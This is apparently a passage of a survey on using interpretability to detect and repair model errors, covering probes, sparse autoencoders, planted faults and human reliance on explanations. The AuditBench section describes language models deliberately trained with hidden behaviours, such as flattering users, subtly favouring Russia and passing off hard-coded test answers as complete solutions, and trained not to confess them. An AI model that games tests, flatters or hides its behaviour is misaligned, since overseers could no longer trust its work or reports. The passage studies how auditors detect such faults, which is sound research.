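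Graphs of correct answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, and depended less on a single hub. They also had more activity in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18, while incorrect answers relied more on early layers. Guo and colleagues interpret the pattern as deeper integration of the evidence. One measure doesn't clearly support this, because they define it as two tokens feeding into a third but later interpret it as one token feeding into several. Harder questions might also produce both sparser graphs and more errors.

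A classifier trained on half of these graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate on the other half than the model was when asked whether its own answer was correct. Asking the model is a weak baseline, and the result can't show that the graph is necessary without a comparison with a plain probe.

Guo and colleagues also tested a change based on the graphs. When the documents included distracting passages, the words of the question influenced one another less in early layers for wrong answers, and the question had more influence on answer words taken from the documents. They increased attention within the question by 50%, halved early attention to the documents, and strengthened the question's later connection to the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. But they appear to have found the pattern and tested the change on the same 667 questions,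 and they didn't compare it with arbitrary changes of the same size.

### Probes for truth and hallucination

Probes are much cheaper than graphs. In the simplest version, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, the estimated probability of a hallucination is

p = σ(**w**·**u**)

Here **u** is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token, **w** is the direction the probe has learned, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If **w**·**u** is 2, the probe estimates a probability of 0.88. The probe can run before the model answers, using only the question, or afterwards. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes probes that run during generation. One marks where a name or other entity begins and ends, and another predicts whether the model made it up.

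*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared probes with methods that ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best probe's AUROC exceeded theirs by a median of 0.453. The gap is this large partly because the repeated-question methods did poorly. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so they must have been close to guessing or worse in at least half of the combinations. More complex probes improved on the AUROC of linear ones by at most 0.01.

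A similar check exists for image classifiers. Manovi (2026), in *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, records which classes each layer's activations support and compares this record with the typical pattern for the class the network predicted. Departures from the pattern were associated with classification errors, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial attacks. The method needs little computation, which suits its intended use on board satellites.

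A probe with a high score may be detecting something other than truth. If the model is told to answer truthfully in every training example, and does so, the probe may have learned to detect the answer that the instructions call for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that ordinary validation can't distinguish these possibilities, because the true answer is also the instructed answer in the validation examples. Testers need examples in which the two answers differ, such as those where the model is told to answer falsely.

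### What happens when the wording changes

Earlier studies disagree about how far truth probes transfer. According to Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, some researchers have argued that models represent truth consistently across tasks, but many have found that probes fail on new datasets or subjects. To test whether the probe or the model's activations cause these failures, Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. If the new probes still did badly, the true and false statements must have become harder to tell apart in the activations.

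The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish. Perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict, measured how unfamiliar the altered text was. On simple statements, probes of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct began with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell as perplexity rose. The pattern held across ten models and four datasets, although the decline was much smaller for some models than for others. Statements that the model had originally judged correctly lost separability about as fast as the rest.

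Translation harmed the probes more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest. An earlier study had found that truth probes fail on negated statements, but adding "not" did not harm the more complex type of probe here, so the earlier failure apparently came from the trained probe rather than the activations.

The probes may still be good error detectors despite these results. Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each statement was true, and on the simple statements its answers deteriorated faster than the probes did. If a model no longer recognises a garbled statement as true, its activations may accurately reflect that. The alterations were also mostly unnatural, because the researchers could not reliably produce ordinary paraphrases that were unfamiliar enough.

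Two studies from 2026 tested rewording more directly, with very different results. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* examined models trained to give wrong answers. A direction in their activations separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Replacing words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back, which suggests that the direction depended on the exact wording.

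In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), by contrast, a probe for correctness still scored 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen. But the rewording only added phrases such as "To be precise" before the same answer, which is a much easier test than rewording the question.

### Readable features against plain probes

A plain probe may use thousands of activations, and its direction often has no obvious meaning beyond the label the probe was trained to predict. A probe that uses only a few sparse autoencoder features is easier to inspect. It might also be more dependable, because a person can check whether it relies on relevant concepts or on spurious correlations in the training data.

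In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five kinds of probe on the model's own activations.

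Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether access to autoencoder features would improve results for a practitioner who chooses a method for each task using separate validation data. They used validation data because choosing by test score would favour whichever side had more attempts. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose the features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The features also brought no average improvement with very few examples or very unequal classes.

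In the tests with wrong training labels, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one classifier of each type directly, and sparse features again had no average advantage. Sparse features did help in the image experiments of *Beyond Interpretability*, perhaps because those had many more classes. On eight tasks with shifted test data, such as another language, plain probes usually did better. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the tests at the layer where plain probes performed best, which may have favoured those probes a little.

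Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team obtained a similar result for harmful requests. They were detecting a property of the user's prompt rather than a mistake by the model, but the choice between readable features and plain probes is the same. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new tricks for disguising harmful requests and new ways of making harmless ones look harmful.

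A plain linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. No single autoencoder feature fit even the training data well. About 20 features together were enough for familiar prompts, but they did noticeably worse than the plain probe on new ones, partly because the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. A probe trained on the autoencoder's full reconstruction lost only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but 0.048 on new ones. It is also plausible that the autoencoder had no feature for the concept, since most of the designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered few of the known features.

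The readable features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before training either kind of probe, so the readable features contributed to the plain probe's success. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by looking at the texts that activated a plain probe most strongly. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong competing method.

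Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied to the Google DeepMind team that these experiments don't test how well autoencoders separate a model's concepts. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, because a label such as "harmful" may depend on many concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let people apply their understanding to choose which features a classifier may use.

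Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a similar approach on three tasks, using a language model to rank the features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task seemed to need all eight. The Google DeepMind team replied to Marks that it had changed direction because of many disappointing results, not just this one, and that a large gap on an important task still counts against autoencoders.

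A simple probe can therefore be excellent at detecting wrong answers even if nobody can explain the direction it uses, and a clearly labeled feature can be poor at it. The fingerprints of Zhao and colleagues are partly interpretable, because each number has a clear definition but an engineer can't tell from a high density which part of the reasoning failed.

### Why most alarms can be false

When errors are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of steps that are wrong, t the share of wrong steps that the detector flags, and f the share of correct steps that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are right is

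p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

In the arithmetic data of Zhao and colleagues, 1.2% of steps were wrong. At the setting that caught 95% of them, the detector also flagged 37.09% of the correct steps. For 10,000 steps, this gives:

| | Wrong steps | Correct steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 9,880 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 114 | 3,664 | 3,778 |

Only 114 of the 3,778 alarms (3%) are right, even though the detector's AUROC is 0.92. If half the steps were wrong, as in Guo and colleagues' balanced test sets, 72% of the same detector's alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right on the real arithmetic data, the detector could flag only about 1.2% of the correct steps.

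The word problems contain more errors, but to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the detector also had to flag 79.61% of the correct ones. About 7.8% of the flagged steps would be wrong, compared with 6.6% of all steps, so the detector would hardly help. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more errors.

A detector can save work even if most of its alarms are false. Someone checking arithmetic steps at random would have to check about 83 to find one error, but only about 33 if they checked flagged steps. This is worthwhile if each check takes a lot of effort and the detector takes little computation, but attribution graphs currently take a lot.

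## Tracing and repairing known faults

A detector can flag a wrong answer without showing what caused it. To stop the mistake from recurring, engineers have to locate its source, explain how that source produces the mistake, and repair it without causing new ones. Suppose a network diagnoses arthritis partly from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. An engineer might discover that the tag matters without learning why, or might switch off every unit that responds to it and find that the network needed some of them to detect bone.

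Readable structure has helped most with repairing a network's reliance on an unwanted concept that people can recognise. It has also helped engineers trace at least one real fault to the training data. It has rarely beaten simpler methods at finding faults that nobody had described in advance.

### Planting a fault

When a network fails in ordinary use, researchers often don't know the true cause, so they can't tell whether an explanation of the failure is right. To get around this, they plant a fault by altering the training data so that the network learns a particular mistake. They confirm that it has learned the mistake, then check whether a tool or a person can find the fault. They also need a network without the fault for comparison, to check that the tool doesn't report faults everywhere.

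Most of these experiments vary the tool and keep the network the same, so they test whether a readable account of a network helps people find faults. They do not test whether faults are easier to find in a cleaner network. To test that directly, researchers would have to plant the same fault in a clean network and a messy one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to rely on the backgrounds, and sorted them with 97% accuracy when they contained no animals. Heat maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on an answer, correctly highlighted the background.

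People used this clue less than one might expect. In the same study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. The median rating was 2 or 3 for a classifier that relied on backgrounds, depending on the type of heat map, and 3 or 4 for a sound one. Most participants noticed that the heat map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

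Heat maps did not help identify wrong labels. When the researchers swapped the labels on 10% of the training pictures, the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the one for the same picture with its correct label, with a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Participants firmly rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels, but mostly because its answers were wrong, which they could see without a heat map.

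### Cues that people know about and cues they don't

The bird and dog test doesn't show whether an explanation can reveal a misleading cue that the engineer has never thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding a cue to other images made it choose the class associated with that cue more than 85% of the time.

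They compared heat maps with two other types of explanation. One ranks the training images that most influenced an answer. The other is a concept test, which measures how strongly the network's answer depends on a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with examples.

The heat maps and the concept test could confirm that a network relied on the tag or the stripes if the user already suspected it. They worked poorly for the blur, even when the user suspected it. Heat maps also often highlighted the tag in networks that didn't use it.

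The researchers simulated an unknown cue by comparing the heat maps of sound and faulty networks on images without the cue. If the maps look alike, the engineer gets no warning. They concluded that the maps could not reveal the fault, but the evidence is less clear. On the hand X-rays, three of the four kinds of heat map had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. However, an engineer usually has only one network and doesn't know what a sound network's map would look like.

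The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. They warned only some participants about possible misleading cues. With no explanation and no warning, the median rating was 4 for the sound and faulty networks alike. The table gives the median ratings for each type of explanation.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
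|---|---|---|---|---|

| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, heat maps and concept tests lowered its rating, but only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The concept test is limited as a way to discover faults because it examines only the concepts that somebody thinks to supply.

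### Reconstructing a trigger

A heat map can reveal a cue only if the cue appears in the images people inspect. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that avoid this problem by constructing images to provoke the fault. The researchers planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. For example, adding a smiley emoji to a photograph made the classifier label it "bullfrog" 96% of the time, and a fork in the scene led to the label "cicada" 31% of the time.

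Nine tools each produced images meant to resemble the triggers. For each tool, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No tool helped people succeed more than half the time on average. None worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of jaguar fur.

Tools that visualised inner units strongly associated with the wrong answer were less useful than tools that visualised the output unit for that answer. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognises a trigger through many units together, and that inner units also respond to many unrelated things. A network with cleaner units might reduce both problems, but the experiment didn't include one.

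These results may overstate how well the tools would work on natural faults. Planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the answer, which should make the planted fault easier to find.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In more recent tests, researchers plant whole behaviours in language models. In one such test, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective, but a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, so they could compare many tools on the same faults.

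Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, to each show one of 14 behaviours. These included flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off code with hard-coded test answers as a complete solution. Each copy learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and then received one of two kinds of training against confessing. Covering every combination produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

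The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. That tool used another language model to write many varied pieces of text, which the investigated model then continued.

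Tools that examined or altered activations raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse using these tools than using chat alone. This is discouraging because looking inside a model should be most valuable when the model hides its behaviour well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any group of models. Barez and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

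Autoencoders helped substantially in one case. A group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs on one such model. With autoencoders, it succeeded in eight of 16, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. However, two tools that didn't use the model's internals each succeeded in 15 of 16.

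Another case shows the difference between locating a fault and explaining it. In a model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder had a feature closely related to the fault, which represented the input and output formats of programming-contest problems. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of such evidence.

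They also cite a more favourable result by Julian Minder and colleagues, in which an AI investigator compared a model's activations before and after further training on a narrow subject. It inferred the subject much more accurately than investigators that could only prompt the model. The comparison requires an earlier version of the model, which its developer would normally have. But narrow training may leave unusually readable traces, so a fault that developed gradually from varied data could be harder to find.

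### Correcting a concept

Engineers can build readable parts into a network instead of searching for them in an ordinary one. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, then calculates its answer from those concepts alone.

An invented bird classifier might use two concepts, webbed feet (w) and a hooked beak (h), each scored from 0 to 1:

duck = 3w − h

hawk = 2h − w

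For a photograph of a duck with muddy feet, the model predicts w = 0.2 and h = 0.4. The duck scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the hawk 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model answers "hawk". A birdwatcher sees that the feet are webbed and changes w to 1. The duck now scores 2.6 and the hawk −0.2, so the model answers "duck".

This is an unusually direct way to locate and explain a mistake, but the correction fixes only one answer. The model will probably make the same mistake on the next photograph of muddy feet unless engineers retrain the part that recognises them. Correction is most useful when people can judge the concepts more easily than the answer, as a doctor might with features of an X-ray. Lee and colleagues cite Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020), who reported significantly better predictions about knee osteoarthritis after experts edited the concepts a model had predicted. The method depends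 on concepts that experts have chosen and labelled, and these may not carry over to another task or even another dataset.

The score for a named concept may also carry information that the name doesn't suggest, a problem called leakage. Suppose the bird classifier has to distinguish mallards from teals, both of which have webbed feet. During training it could learn to give mallards a webbed-feet score of 0.90 and teals 0.95, and to answer "teal" whenever the score is above 0.925. Both scores look like a confident "yes", but the difference between them identifies the species. If a birdwatcher changes a mallard's score from 0.90 to 1, the answer changes from "mallard" to "teal", even though the mallard does have webbed feet.

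Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop this particular leak. The model could then tell mallards from teals only if the experts added a concept that distinguishes them, such as head colour. Leakage can therefore make a readable model look more accurate than its concepts justify, and make its explanations wrong.

### Removing an unwanted concept

Sam Marks, who defended autoencoders against the results on harmful requests, had earlier helped develop SHIFT, a method for repairing ordinary networks. People inspect the autoencoder features that contribute most to a classifier's answers, judge which ones are irrelevant to the task, and switch those off. If necessary, engineers then retrain the classifier on the same data.

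The researchers trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses in short professional biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant for the smaller of two language models, and 43 of 46 for the larger one. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy at identifying profession.

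| Classifier | Pythia 70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 61.9% | 67.7% |
| Random features switched off | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| Units most responsible for the bias switched off | 75.5% | 65.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 95.0% |
| A version of a concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% |

The comparison with units is some of the best evidence that readable structure helps with repair. The researchers chose which units to switch off using balanced data that SHIFT didn't have, but this repair still worked less well than SHIFT, because the units involved in recognising gender also helped recognise the profession. Autoencoder features separated the two more cleanly.

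The Gemma result also shows why a repair needs a check for side effects. After SHIFT, the classifier's answers were almost unrelated to gender, but its accuracy was only 76% because the repair had also removed useful information. Retraining restored accuracy, and the bias didn't return even though the training data were still biased.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this test was too easy. In Pythia, switching off just ten features raised accuracy to 85.6%, nearly as much as switching off all 55 did. These ten represent individual words before the network has processed them. Deleting words such as "she" and "Mr" from the training biographies also worked, and it required no autoencoder. A new classifier trained on the edited biographies reached 86.5% at the layer the original classifier used and 93.7% at an earlier layer.

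SHIFT has an advantage in principle over deleting words, because engineers can discover from the features that gender is the problem instead of having to know it beforehand. But here, anyone who read a few of the training biographies would probably notice that all the professors were men. A harder test would use an unwanted concept that doesn't depend on particular words, such as a preference for answers that please the user over correct ones.

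*SAEBench* (2025) turns the method into an automatic score, using both biographies and product reviews. If A is the classifier's accuracy, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves:

(A after repair − A before) / (A with ideal training − A before)

For SHIFT on Pythia without retraining, this score would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. But the benchmark's features are selected using a probe trained to predict the unwanted concept, such as gender. So it measures how cleanly engineers can remove a known concept, not whether reading the features would help them discover an unknown one.

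Repairs that strengthen or weaken features can be less dependable outside such tests. Lee and colleagues point out that changing one feature may affect several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. Editing a single stored fact can also have side effects.

### Faults that nobody planted

Developers' reports on their own models are less controlled than these experiments, but they describe faults that arose by accident. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a tool that describes activations in words helped researchers find the training data that caused this.

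A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, on the theory that this requires an informative description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the researchers confirmed their findings about Claude by independent methods. It also reports that AI investigators with the tool did better than those without it at diagnosing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

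The wrong-language case shows that a readable account of activations can help trace a real fault to its source, at least before a model's release. The tool may not have been necessary, since searching the training data for English questions with foreign-language answers might also have worked. Without a comparison, nobody knows which would have been faster.

The descriptions also need checking, because they can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on the language model Qwen2.5-7B in which training started from entirely implausible descriptions. The resulting tool rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. As with leakage in a concept bottleneck, the words can carry the information the next stage needs without meaning what they appear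 to mean.

Some faults leave enough evidence in a model's answers to be traced. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's released models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had rewarded such metaphors too highly. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

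The habit had also spread to other personalities through a feedback loop in training, so withdrawing the Nerdy personality could not fully fix it. OpenAI withdrew that personality in March 2026 and also removed the faulty reward. Simple counts gave a strong clue here because the fault involved distinctive words and was concentrated in one setting. They would be much less useful for a fault such as subtly biased advice, which has no distinctive words to count.

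## How people use transparent models

People who use a model to price an apartment or diagnose a patient usually have to accept or overrule its answer quickly, while engineers repairing a model have time to investigate it. A large set of experiments found that seeing a model's formula could make people worse at judging when to overrule it. Many people expect readable models to improve these decisions because users can see how the models work.

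### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The simpler of two models used this formula:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 788 square feet, this model gives $878,000. The other model added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

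The researchers randomly assigned people to the two-input or the eight-input model, and either showed or hid the formula. For all but one of the test apartments, both models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of ten ordinary apartments and two unusual ones. Participants who had a model guessed its prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate. The table shows averages for the ordinary apartments, from the version of the paper published in 2021.

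| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their estimate and the model's | Error in their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
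| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the two-input formula made it much easier for people to predict the model's output, but they didn't follow the model more closely. Doing so would have helped, since copying its predictions would have given an average error of about $165,000. Having a model reduced people's errors by at least $83,000, while the way it was presented changed them by at most $16,000.

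### When the model was badly wrong

One of the unusual apartments, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at $1.5 million because they add $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

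The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-input model overpriced it by $541,000. People who saw a formula made larger errors on this apartment than people who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people busy reading the formula failed to notice the odd apartment because of information overload. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and showing the formula did no harm. Another possible explanation is that, in the first two experiments, people who understood the formula had just written down a high price as their guess of the model's prediction, which may have pulled their own estimate upwards.

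The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-input model. Half the participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

| Average estimate | Formula visible | Formula hidden | Formula visible, with message | Formula hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
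| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, seeing the formula raised estimates by about $110,000 for both apartments. With the message, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one.

This fits the overload explanation, as does the poor performance of people who saw the eight-input formula, the most detailed display. But the message also asked people to consider the unusual layout, which could have helped even if the problem was that the formula made the high price seem justified. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned. In either case, a warning about unusual inputs helped people correct the model, and the formula alone did not.

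### When more trust helps

A user can accept or reject a model's answer, and the answer can be right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **User rejects** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

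Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. If the model is right on a share q of questions, and the user accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, their joint accuracy is

q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

The table compares three invented users. Each works with a model that is right 80% of the time on familiar cases and 30% of the time on unusual ones.

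| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Joint accuracy, familiar cases | Joint accuracy, unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 50% | 66% | 56% |
| Trusting | 90% | 70% | 78% | 48% |
| Discerning | 90% | 30% | 86% | 76% |

The trusting user accepts every kind of advice at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the cautious user. This raises joint accuracy on familiar cases and lowers it on unusual ones. Even on familiar cases, the trusting user does slightly worse than the model alone. Only the discerning user does better than the model on both kinds of case. Joint accuracy can therefore rise because users accept more advice or because they judge it better, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) warns that this measure can't distinguish between the two.

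In practice, people rely on AI both too little and too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review that found that under-reliance is more common than over-reliance, so an explanation that simply increases trust may sometimes help. But over-reliance can be severe. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

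### Whether people and models do better together

Researchers use the term complementary performance when a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found none in the earlier studies of explanations that it reviewed. In each study, the person and model together did worse than the model alone. The models were much more accurate than the people, which left little room for people to improve on the models' decisions.

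Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

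Relative skill did affect how well people and models performed together. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, a model identified birds with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, and together they reached 90%. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, the model scored 73%, people 55%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. If so, an explanation may be of little use to someone who doesn't know enough to check it.

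In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to search for and analyse newer experiments, all of which involved generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers treat that finding as exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. People could also gain more by accepting more of a strong model's advice without getting better at judging it.

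### Explanations written by language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, were not significantly more accurate than those without help.

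Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference in accuracy, but it had no significant effect in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

Radiologists who saw the ranked list also followed wrong advice more often. When the list's first diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own in 63 to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31% with little or no explanation. The comparison is rough because the number of cases with wrong advice differed between formats. But it gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning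 helped radiologists catch the model's errors, since those who saw little or no explanation caught them about as often.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates, 25 in each group, to judge a language model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. The participants could not easily check the answers themselves, and half of the answers were wrong.

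| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, because written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Arguments both for and against an answer look most promising for catching mistakes, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

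People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In the same study, a different model wrote the one-sided argument after the AI had answered, yet participants said 83% of the time that it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the AI's own written reasoning. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) similarly found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how well the explanations helped them anticipate a model's behaviour.

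Some results with experts are more favourable. In a manufacturing task in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts who had explanations had a median error rate one fifth that of experts who had only a black-box model. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported better diagnostic performance. However, most compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, so much of the gain may have come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations.

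In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant generally did better than either people or the assistant alone, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. This comparison tested the assistant as a whole, so it can't show whether its explanations caused the improvement.

### Readable models in high-stakes decisions

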